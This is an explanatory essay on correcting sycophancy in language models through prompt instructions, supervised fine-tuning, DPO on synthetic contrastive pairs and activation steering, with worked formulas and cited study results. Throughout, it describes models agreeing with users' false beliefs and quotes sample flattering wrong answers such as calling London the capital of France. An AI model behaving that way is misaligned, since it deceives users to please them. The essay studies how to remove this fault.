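# Synthetic contrastive examples and activation steering as methods for correcting model behaviour

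## The problem of correcting one behaviour in a trained model

Sycophancy in a language model is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. A sycophantic model answers Paris when a user simply asks for the capital of France, but answers London when the user writes "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", an example prompt from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The model can already give the right answer, so teaching it more facts wouldn't correct this. A developer wants to remove the effect of the user's stated belief without changing anything else.

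A developer can try to correct one behaviour in a trained model in two main ways. The first is to train the model further on contrastive pairs, each containing a wrong answer that shows the behaviour and a corrected answer to the same prompt. The second is to leave the model's weights unchanged and add a steering vector to its internal activations while it runs. In both cases, the target behaviour is agreement with false beliefs, and any other change the correction causes is a side effect.

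In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed with 2,500 false addition statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model disagreed nearly 100% of the time. But when the prompt introduced the user as a professor of mathematics who accepted the statement, models of every size tended to switch to agreeing with it.

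Those models are old, but newer ones have the same fault. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four recent models in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They define factual sycophancy as a shift from the answer the model would otherwise give towards a mistaken belief that the user offers without support. Measuring it therefore takes two versions of each question, one neutral and one with the false belief added. To exclude errors the model would have made anyway, they keep only the questions it answers correctly in the neutral version, then count how often it adopts the wrong option when the false belief is added.

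Researchers disagree about the cause of sycophancy. The usual explanation is training on human preferences. The answers people prefer often agree with the user, and they also tend to be longer and more polite. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement as one of several surface attributes that a model can learn from such data. Shapira and colleagues think this explanation overstates the role of the user's approval. Their models also followed false claims from third parties, and did so more often when the prompt described the source as reliable. Telling the model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. On this view, sycophancy is an excess of a useful behaviour, revising an answer in light of new information, and a blunt correction will suppress some useful revision too.

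### Why an instruction in the prompt may not suffice

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to flatter. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao not to go along with the user's view unless the proposition was true. They tested the models on 12,165 questions from Chinese search queries, to be answered with yes, no or uncertain.

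When the prompt contained a false belief and Doubao answered without a reasoning step, the instruction cut wrong answers from 21.6% to 12.3%. It also cut correct answers from 42.1% to 37.8% and raised "uncertain" answers from 36.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy did not improve for DeepSeek either, but it rose by up to 7.2 percentage points for Qwen. When the user's belief was right, the instruction lowered the share of correct answers for all three models, with and without reasoning, though some of the lost answers may have been correct only because the model agreed with the user.

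These figures come from a single wording of the warning against flattery. That prompt also defined when to answer "uncertain", which the plain prompt did not, so part of the drift towards uncertainty may come from the definition rather than the warning. But Shapira and colleagues saw something similar with other instructions. Although these mentioned only the user, the models also became less willing to accept information from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. Across the four recent models, the decline in deference to the user and the decline in deference to these other sources had a correlation of 0.87. Better wording might work better, but these results give developers enough reason to look for a correction inside the model.

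### Probabilities, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

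$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *y<sub>t</sub>* its token number *t*. If an answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Researchers mostly work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A sycophantic model gives Paris a higher probability than London after the neutral question, but reverses that order once the user has named London. A correction has to make Paris more probable than London after the second prompt too.

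A model's weights are the numbers set during training. There are billions of them, arranged in matrices, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes by passing a particular prompt through those matrices, so they change with the prompt.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, that starts out as a representation of the token. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at one position in a single line, which in slightly simpler notation reads:

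$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

The vector *h* after layer *ℓ* is the vector before it plus two terms, *a* and *f*. Attention produces *a* using information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network produces *f* from the current position alone. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

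Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. It does no processing itself, and it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. Steering is possible because a vector from outside the model can be added to the stream in the same way.

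A developer can try to correct a fault by changing the model's weights or by shifting its activations. The new weights are used to process every later prompt, including prompts unrelated to the fault. An activation shift leaves the weights unchanged, lasts only while it is applied, and has a strength set by a single number. It is easier to undo than a weight change but not necessarily more precise, because all later layers use the altered activations, including for computations unrelated to the fault.

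### Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to change the weights. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the weights in small steps so that those answers become more probable. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is for one example

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where *θ* stands for the weights, *π<sub>θ</sub>* for the model that has them and *y<sub>w</sub>* for the corrected answer. The first, large-scale round of training on ordinary text uses the same objective, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, adds no other. SFT never sees the wrong answer. It lowers that answer's probability only indirectly, because probabilities have to sum to one.

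Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, uses both answers. Before training starts the developer makes a frozen copy of the model, the reference model *π*<sub>ref</sub>. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

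Here *g<sub>w</sub>* is the corrected answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model, and *g<sub>l</sub>* is the same quantity for the wrong answer, *y<sub>l</sub>*. The sigmoid function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* is a positive constant that the developer chooses.

Suppose that, once the user has named London, the reference model gives the corrected answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong answer 0.6. At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference, so both gains are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training moves the two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.3, the corrected answer's gain is log 2 and the wrong answer's is −log 2, a difference of 1.386. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. The loss depends only on the difference between the gains, so it would also have fallen if both probabilities had dropped, provided the wrong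 answer's had dropped by the larger factor.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older and more laborious procedure. Developers first train a separate reward model to score answers as people would. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty, scaled by *β*, for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem, in which the ideal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward. Solving for *r* gives *β* times the answer's gain over the reference, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards. The constant cancels in that difference,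 leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. Developers therefore don't need a reward model, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the procedure comes to resemble ordinary supervised learning.

Each training step raises the corrected answer's log-probability and lowers the wrong answer's. The effect is strongest on pairs where the wrong answer's log-probability has gained more, relative to the reference model, than the corrected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. A larger constant *β* keeps the model closer to the reference, because a smaller difference in gains is then enough to make the loss low.

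### Three tests for a correction

A correction should make a fault rarer, both on the kind of prompt the developer used for the correction and on new kinds, and it should change nothing else. Chen, Wen and Kirchner evaluate corrections along these lines in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In their study, AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, and try to improve the scores on a known set of benchmarks. A further benchmark is hidden from the agents. For sycophancy, it consists of conversations in which the user starts from a false premise and keeps pushing. A last set of benchmarks checks general capability.

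The hidden benchmark is needed because a model can pass the first test by reacting to a particular phrase. If every training prompt contains "I think the answer is", the model may learn to resist that phrase but still give in to others. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) offers useful alternatives, including the hesitant "Could there be some doubt here?", the personal "My teachers always said" and the flat "It's definitely". Shapira and colleagues also vary the questions, and in some of their prompts the user objects only after the model has answered.

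A model that contradicted every user would do very well on all of this, so the third test has to include users who are right and sources that deserve belief. Shapira and colleagues found that when half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. The lower rate does not by itself show that Opus is the better model, because Opus accepted the same suggestions only 27% of the time when they came from a source described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

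Researchers often measure general capability with three public benchmarks. MMLU tests knowledge with about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects. GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems that a model has to work through to reach a single number. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length. Under strict scoring, a response passes only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt.

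A correction may damage a model without causing a significant fall on these benchmarks, partly because the test detects only large drops. Chen and colleagues use 300 questions from MMLU and 200 each from GSM8K and IFEval, and they reject a method only if the corrected model's 95% confidence interval lies wholly below the original's. With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends a little over 6 points to either side, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than about 12 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13. The best method for each of the ten faults lowered the IFEval score, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. They say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

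More questions would narrow the intervals, but they would not detect damage to abilities that no benchmark in the set covers. Shapira and colleagues took two small open models and set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each to zero, choosing those that contributed most to sycophantic answers and least to ordinary ones. Sycophancy fell, and scores for reading, factual recall and programming stayed close to the original. But the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the same weights were selected again, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection on fresh samples. The two behaviours seem to depend partly on the same weights, and the standard benchmarks did not show this overlap.

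Training a model to change one character trait can also change others. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, models trained to sound warmer also became more sycophantic, which raised their error rate by 11 percentage points when users stated false beliefs. Standard MMLU questions don't include a user's beliefs, so the benchmark could not have detected this effect.

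## What a contrastive pair is and how synthetic ones are made

A contrastive pair is one prompt with a wrong answer and a corrected answer. In the London example, the prompt could be "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The wrong answer could be "Yes, you're right! The capital of France is London." The corrected answer could be "The capital of France is Paris. London is the capital of the United Kingdom."

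A developer who writes this pair cares about two differences. The corrected answer names the right city, and it doesn't endorse the user's belief. The rest are accidents of wording:

- The wrong answer opens with "Yes", the corrected one with a plain statement.
- The wrong answer speaks to the user directly ("you're"), and the corrected one doesn't.
- The wrong answer has an exclamation mark and a warmer tone.
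- The wrong answer has 9 words and the corrected one 14.
- The wrong answer names the capital in its second sentence, the corrected one in its first.
- The corrected answer mentions a second city and adds a fact about a country the user didn't ask about.

Nothing in the pair marks the first two differences as the important ones, and training can act on every difference. The accidental differences are called spurious features. If the same one recurs in thousands of pairs, the model may learn it as a habit.

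A single good demonstration pairs the same prompt with only the corrected answer, so it contains no example of the fault. A correction trace puts the error and its repair into one text: "The capital of France is London. Wait, London is in the United Kingdom. The capital of France is Paris." A model that learns to reproduce the whole trace also learns to write the error. Opposed prompts give the model different instructions. One tells it to be honest even if the user is wrong, and the other tells it to please the user. Developers use opposed prompts to generate contrastive pairs and to compute steering vectors.

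A pair is synthetic when a program or language model wrote at least one of its answers. The main methods for making such pairs differ in where the two answers come from and how the developer knows which is better.

### Revising an answer

A developer can get a corrected answer by having a model revise a wrong one. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model first answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer using a principle from a written list, the "constitution", and rewrites the answer to address the criticism. The constitution replaced human labels for harmlessness, although people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. SFT uses only the final revision as a demonstration, but a developer who also keeps the first draft has a contrastive pair.

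D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, turned this into a method for making pairs called CLAIR. They sample an answer from the model they want to train, and a stronger model revises it as lightly as possible. The original becomes the wrong answer and the revision the corrected one. In their experiments they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used GPT-4-turbo as the reviser, and took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In one pair, the reviser kept most of a text about Paris but corrected a count of restaurants from two to three.

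Because the wrong answers are on-policy, they contain the model's own mistakes. But the reviser's instructions were to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, which is much broader than removing one fault. To correct sycophancy, a developer would collect answers in which the model gives in to a user's false belief and ask the reviser to change only that.

### Using the source of an answer as its label

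A developer can also label answers by how they were generated, without judging them. RLCD, a method that Yang, Klein and colleagues published in 2023, does this with opposed prompts. The same model answers a question twice, once with an instruction to show the wanted behaviour and once with an instruction to show its opposite. The developer then removes both instructions and attaches the two answers to the plain question, with the first marked as preferred. RLCD uses the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, but they suit DPO equally well. The method takes little effort, and the labels are fairly safe because the second instruction exaggerates the fault. However, it also exaggerates whatever accompanies the fault, so a model told to please the user will probably gush as well as agree.

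Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, use model size instead of instructions to create the contrast. A small model writes the preferred answer to each prompt, and an even smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. Nobody checks the individual pairs, so the rejected answer is sometimes better. Both models can be weaker than the one being trained. Geng and colleagues used answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. On average over 11 benchmarks, the trained model matched Tülu 3, which started from the same model but learned from answers by much larger models. Scoring those answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

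They hypothesize that the difference in quality between two answers can improve a model even if neither answer is as good as what the model already produces. They also prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Even when two teachers are each misleading on their own, the difference between their labels points in the right direction as long as one teacher is better than the other.

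### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

A pair from two weak models may not contain a corrected answer. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) deliberately made such pairs for tasks where nobody has a right answer. They sampled ten answers per question from each of three models and discarded every correct one. GPT-4o scored the remaining answers from 0 to 5, and Yao and colleagues paired answers whose scores were far apart. In a task about the shortest route through a network, where the right length is 5, an answer of 8 would ideally rank above 11. The equivalent for sycophancy would be to prefer "I'd have said Paris, but you may well be right" to "Yes, it's London".

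Each training run used DPO on Llama 3 8B with 4,000 pairs. The best set of pairs with only wrong answers raised accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points over four tasks. On the shortest-route task, accuracy rose from 14.2% to 30.3%, slightly above the 26.8% reached with pairs that included a right answer. But that task seems to be the exception. On a multiple-choice knowledge task, pairs with a right answer raised accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, while the best result from wrong answers alone was 62.7%. The test sets were also small, with about 60 questions for most tasks. For factual sycophancy, a right answer is usually easy to get, so there is little reason to leave it out.

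### Putting the pressure into the prompt

All these recipes work on the answers. Correcting sycophancy also depends on the prompts, because the fault appears only when the user has expressed a belief.

Wei and colleagues, whose models agreed with a professor's false sums, built their 2023 training data from templates. They took statements labelled true or false in public datasets and inserted each into a prompt in which an invented user agrees or disagrees with it. The target answer depends only on whether the statement is true, and the user's opinion is independent of that. They also dropped statements that the model got wrong when no user was present, since a model can't learn to stick to knowledge it doesn't have. They used only the correct label, for SFT, but adding the opposite label would give a contrastive pair with almost no incidental differences, because the labels are short. In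 2024 Khan and colleagues applied DPO to sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers that a GPT model had written.

A more recent study tests whether the pressure in the prompt is necessary. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) insert wrong answers into training prompts, either as a suggestion from the user or as earlier replies by the model. They train three small open models on these prompts, using either DPO or reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. For comparison, they train the same models by the same methods on prompts without the wrong answers. One set of models learned from ARC, a collection of school science questions, and another from ToMBench, which tests reasoning about other people's thoughts.

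Gemma-2-2B answered 85.7% of the ARC questions correctly without a suggested answer, and 57.0% when the user suggested a wrong one. Ordinary DPO on the questions themselves left the model about as easy to mislead as before (53.6%). DPO with errors in the prompts raised that figure to 68.5%, and reinforcement learning with errors raised it to 87.3%.

Nam and colleagues report that, when the user made a wrong suggestion, accuracy averaged over models and tasks was 35% higher in relative terms with error-laden DPO than with ordinary DPO. The corresponding gain for reinforcement learning was 60%. The DPO gain came mostly from social reasoning, where the average difference was about 21 percentage points, compared with about 2 on science and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, did worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where its accuracy under a wrong suggestion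 fell from 57.4% before training to 53.7% after error-laden DPO.

Side effects on clean prompts look modest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 43.4% to 41.9% after the same training, while Gemma's rose from 10.6% to 14.7%. But the tests of user suggestions included only wrong suggestions. Wei and colleagues avoided this weakness by including some cases where the user was right.

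### Three ways to train on the same material

Once the developer has a prompt, a wrong answer and a corrected answer, they can use SFT on the corrected answer, DPO on the pair, or training on a correction trace made from both answers.

SFT makes the model imitate the corrected answer in every respect, so the result depends on how good that answer is compared with what the model would have written itself. Geng and colleagues removed all answers by strong models from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. SFT on the preferred answers lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same answers, paired with the worse ones, raised it to 64.5. A developer who has a weak model write the corrected answers for a stronger one should therefore expect SFT to do damage well beyond the target behaviour.

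Another of their experiments clearly shows a different weakness of DPO. They counted the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before training, and all the training answers in the table below had fewer than that, except those with nine.

| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
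| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings reduced the model's number of headings towards three, while DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two raised it to 81, with nearly every word a new heading. As Geng and colleagues argue, this strongly supports their hypothesis. It is also a warning for anyone trying to correct a single fault. The pairs taught the model to add headings but not when to stop, and the constant *β*, which is supposed to keep the model near the reference, didn't prevent the overshoot. Training a model to agree slightly less could overshoot in the same way and make it contradict people who are right. But headings are unusually easy to add, so the effect may not be as large for other behaviours.

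The third use, training on the trace, aims to produce a model that notices its own mistakes. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Long Listening Thoughts* with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about audio clips. They start from existing questions with correct reasoning. A language model receives the question, the correct reasoning and a detailed written description of the clip, then writes a plausible but wrong version of the reasoning, of about the same length and format, based on mishearing some detail. A second model continues from the error with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me listen again" and reasons towards the right answer. A final check discards traces that still end in a wrong answer or contain bad reasoning.

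When Kim and colleagues added these traces to the SFT data, accuracy fell. On MMAR, a benchmark of reasoning about speech, sounds and music, it fell from 62.2% to 61.4% with the full dataset, and it fell by similar amounts on two other benchmarks. They attribute this to SFT raising the probability of the whole text, which makes it hard for the model to distinguish the faulty first half from sound reasoning. But without the traces, the model rarely checked or revised its reasoning.

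Kim and colleagues got around this by leaving the traces out of SFT and using them afterwards in DPO. There the preferred answer is the full trace, with both the error and its repair, and the rejected answer is the error without the repair. Both answers begin with the same mistake, so they differ in whether the model recovers. A third of the 60,000 DPO pairs were of this kind, and the rest had correct reasoning as the preferred answer and wrong reasoning as the rejected one. Accuracy on MMAR rose to 63.7%. When they replaced the trace pairs with more of the ordinary ones, accuracy was 62.2%, no improvement over SFT alone.

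Reconsidering modestly improved the model's accuracy. In 1,132 responses where it reconsidered after settling on an answer, it changed a wrong answer to a right one in 8.7% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.9%.

### Invented errors and the model's own errors

CLAIR takes its wrong answers from the model in training, whereas the wrong reasoning in Long Listening Thoughts is invented. Kim and colleagues compared the two sources. In a smaller SFT experiment with 50,000 questions, invented errors gave better results on two benchmarks (74.6% against 72.9%, and 60.2% against 58.3%) and worse results on the third (63.3% against 64.4%). With SFT followed by DPO, the scores were almost the same, at 78.2%, 63.7% and 66.0% with invented errors and 77.9%, 63.7% and 65.8% with the model's own.

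Invented failures may work better in SFT partly because there are more of them. Real failures can be collected only when the model gets a question wrong and writes out its reasoning. From 50,000 questions, one round of sampling yielded 4,100 usable correction traces, while inventing failures yielded 31,400.

Kim and colleagues also measured how probable the errors were under the original model. Their log probabilities convert to a typical probability per token of about 46% for the model's own wrong reasoning and about 8% for the invented kind. SFT on the model's own errors therefore trains it to repeat what it already tends to write, and may entrench those errors. Using them in DPO should do less harm, because training makes the rejected answer less likely.

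Choosing between a model's own errors and invented ones is easier for sycophancy than for audio. A sycophantic model often fails when a prompt contains a false belief, so its own errors are plentiful, and they show the fault as users encounter it. Invented errors are more useful when the fault is rare or when the developer wants one dataset for several models.

### How different the two answers should be

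The accidental differences in the Paris pair suggest a rule of changing as little as possible. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this rule by making four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. The first was CLAIR. In the second, GPT-4-turbo picked the better of two answers by the model being trained. The third used pairs of answers by other models, already scored in UltraFeedback. In the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer, which was preferred to the model's own.

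They trained with several losses, including one of their own called APO-zero. In the notation used above for DPO it reads

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta\, g_w) + \sigma(\beta\, g_l)$$

APO-zero treats the two gains separately, whereas DPO uses only the difference between them. APO-zero therefore rewards a rise in the corrected answer's probability and a fall in the wrong answer's, each regardless of the other.

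The measure of success was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The untrained model scored 41.45% on it. The table gives the change in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints. Overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that occur in both answers.

| Pairs | Overlap | SFT | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light revision (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.95 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
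| Better of two own answers | 39% | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Answers by other models | 18% | −1.95 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Fresh answer by GPT-4-turbo | 24% | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows make the most informative comparison. In both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answer and Llama the rejected one. The fresh answers worked better as demonstrations for SFT, but using them in contrastive pairs made the model worse. With DPO, even the best checkpoint scored 5 points below the untrained model. This is probably because two independently written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality, and training with a contrastive loss can reinforce any of those differences. The probabilities of the answers changed in much the same way during training on both datasets, so a developer watching the training curves would not have noticed the problem.

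The gain of 7.65 points closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo, but it is the most favourable figure in the study. The average gain over all 18 checkpoints was 2.93 points. On a later version of the benchmark, the best checkpoint gained 5.95 points and the average gain was 4.39. The advantage of the lightly revised pairs also depends on APO-zero. With DPO, they did worse than the better-of-two pairs on the first version of the benchmark and about equally well on the second. The revisions also weren't very light, since their overlap of 43% is only a little above the 39% for two separate answers by the same model. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using pairs that differ in everything, but much weaker evidence for making the smallest possible edit.

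There are also reasons to think that a pair can be too close. Suppose the developer trims the Paris pair to "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London". The first five words are the same in both, so their contributions cancel, and the quantity inside the DPO loss becomes

$$g_w - g_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{Paris} \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{Paris} \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{London} \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{London} \mid x, s)}$$

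where *s* is the shared beginning, "The capital of France is". This looks ideal, since length, tone and opening have all dropped out. But a sycophantic model doesn't usually begin with "The capital of France is". It begins with "Yes, you're right!", and the trimmed pair puts no direct pressure on that opening. The model may learn to write Paris after a neutral start and still go wrong at the first word when it answers freely.

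Text after the edit causes a different problem. If two long answers differ only in one word near the beginning, all the text after that word is the same in both. DPO raises the probability of that text after the corrected word and lowers it after the wrong one. Because the two contexts are almost identical, these effects largely cancel, and what remains may have little to do with the fault. Training on very similar answers can also lower the probability of the corrected answer along with that of the wrong one, which is called likelihood displacement.

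Other studies found that larger differences work better. Geng and colleagues found that, as long as the preferred answer is not much worse than what the model itself would write, the benefit depends mainly on the size of the quality gap. In the heading experiment, a gap of zero produced negligible change. Yao and colleagues trained on 4,000 pairs from the tenth with the widest score gaps, and average accuracy rose by 7.0 points. With the same number of pairs from the wider half, it rose by 3.8 points. One reason is that GPT-4o ranked two wrong answers correctly more often in the widest tenth (71% of the time) than in the wider half (64%).

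These findings conflict less than they seem to, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues vary how many things differ between the answers, while Geng and Yao and their colleagues vary how much better one answer is. A good pair would differ a lot in the target behaviour and very little in anything else. This is hard to arrange when the target is general quality, because a much better answer usually differs in other ways too. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues don't determine how much revision is best, but they suggest testing this with a series of increasingly heavy revisions.

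Sycophancy allows a cleaner solution, because changing a word or two can turn agreement into disagreement. If the user wrongly suggests London, the pair can be "No, the capital of France is Paris" and "Yes, the capital of France is London". These answers have the same length and tone, and they differ from the first word, where the model goes wrong. The model could still learn to prefer "No", so the developer can add an equal number of pairs in which the user correctly suggests Paris and the preferred answer begins with "Yes".

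## How incidental differences within pairs become biases

A developer can balance answers that begin with "No" against answers that begin with "Yes" because that difference is easy to see. Most incidental differences are harder to spot. They may still average out over thousands of pairs, for example if the corrected answer is longer in some and shorter in others. Moya and colleagues work out what DPO learns when the differences don't average out, and their formula also shows that averaging out isn't quite enough to prevent bias.

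### What DPO learns from the average pair

Their analysis represents each answer as a list of numbers called features, such as its length, warmth and accuracy. Causal features determine how good the answer is, and the rest are spurious. Subtracting the wrong answer's features from the corrected answer's gives a vector of differences, $\Delta = (\Delta_c, \Delta_s)$, where $\Delta_c$ is the causal part and $\Delta_s$ is the spurious part. In the Paris pair, the length difference is 14 − 9 = 5 words.

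The model in the analysis is much simpler than a transformer. It is log-linear, which means that the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Training changes only the weights in that sum. If *θ* now stands for the change in these weights since the reference model, the corrected answer's lead, *g<sub>w</sub>* − *g<sub>l</sub>*, is each feature's difference times its change in weight, added up. The DPO loss for one pair becomes

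$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\, \theta \cdot \Delta)$$

Before the first step, *θ* is zero, so the sigmoid is ½ for every pair. The gradient of the loss, averaged over the pairs, is therefore −(*β*/2)*μ*, where *μ* is the average of Δ. The first step moves the weights in the direction of *μ*, so if corrected answers are longer on average, it increases the weight on length.

After the first step the leads are no longer zero. While they are small, the sigmoid is close to a straight line, *σ*(*z*) ≈ ½ + *z*/4, and the average gradient is approximately

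$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \text{average of } \Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The matrix Σ holds the second moments of the differences. Its diagonal entries are the average squared size of each difference. Its off-diagonal entries are the average product of two differences, which is positive when they tend to point the same way. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

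$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Take one causal feature, quality, and one spurious feature, length, both scaled so that the average squared difference is 1. Suppose the corrected answers lead by 0.10 in quality and 0.05 in length on average, and the average product of the two differences is 0.2. Writing *a* and *b* for *β* times the weights on quality and length, the equation becomes

$$a + 0.2\,b = 0.20, \qquad 0.2\,a + b = 0.10$$

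The solution is *a* = 0.1875 and *b* = 0.0625. In the trained model, three units of extra length count as much as one unit of quality. The constant *β* doesn't affect this ratio, because doubling *β* halves both weights. Stopping training early would make length count for more relative to quality in this example, because the first step moves the weight on length half as far as the weight on quality.

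### Mean bias and correlation leakage

Moya and colleagues split the spurious weight into two contributions. The first, mean spurious bias, comes from the average lead in length. If quality and length were unrelated (zero instead of 0.2), the scaled weight on length would be 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The second, correlation leakage, comes from the link between the differences in quality and length, and it occurs even when the corrected and wrong answers are equally long on average. In that case, with the link still at 0.2, the weight on length is −0.042, so the model learns to penalise length. This happens because the straight-line approximation turns DPO into a least-squares problem, in which training pushes every pair towards the same score. Pairs with a large lead in quality tend to have a large lead in length too, so penalising length brings their scores closer to those of other pairs.

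In the original example the two contributions are 0.104 and −0.042, which add up to 0.0625. They would cancel if the length lead were 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, the lead that arises because better answers tend to be longer. Under the theorem, a nonzero spurious weight is the generic outcome in the mathematical sense, but there is an important exception. If both answers come from the same source and the labels depend only on quality, in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, then for small leads the length lead is exactly the one at which the contributions cancel, and the spurious weight is zero.

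A bias toward long answers arises only when the preferred answers are longer than their quality explains. Annotators who like long answers will create this excess, as will any method that uses one writer for the corrected answers and another for the wrong ones, as many synthetic pairs do. Forcing the two sides to have equal average length can also create a bias, toward short answers, when better answers naturally run longer.

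### Why more pairs don't help

The solution depends on the data only through *μ* and Σ. A larger sample from the same source gives more precise estimates of both, but the weights still converge on 0.1875 and 0.0625, so the bias remains. Moya and colleagues therefore divide the error after training into two parts. The first is estimation error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs. The second comes from the difference between the training data and the situations the model encounters later, and collecting more of the same data does not reduce it.

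This second part does harm only if the spurious feature starts to behave differently. A preference for length does no harm as long as better answers remain longer by the same amount. Suppose the length lead reverses after training, from 0.05 to −0.05, while the quality lead stays at 0.10. The model's average margin for the better answer over the worse one is *a* times the quality lead plus *b* times the length lead. This margin falls from 0.0219 to 0.0156, a drop of 29%.

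In a simulation with five causal and five spurious features, Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious features in this way. As they increased the number of pairs from 200 to 50,000, accuracy rose on data like the training data, but accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below chance.

### What the simple model leaves out

The log-linear model has a fixed list of features, and training can only reweight them. Training a transformer can also create new features or change how existing ones are represented. Dividing features cleanly into causal and spurious is also a simplification. Agreeing with the user, for example, is spurious when the user is wrong, but it is part of every good answer to a user who is right.

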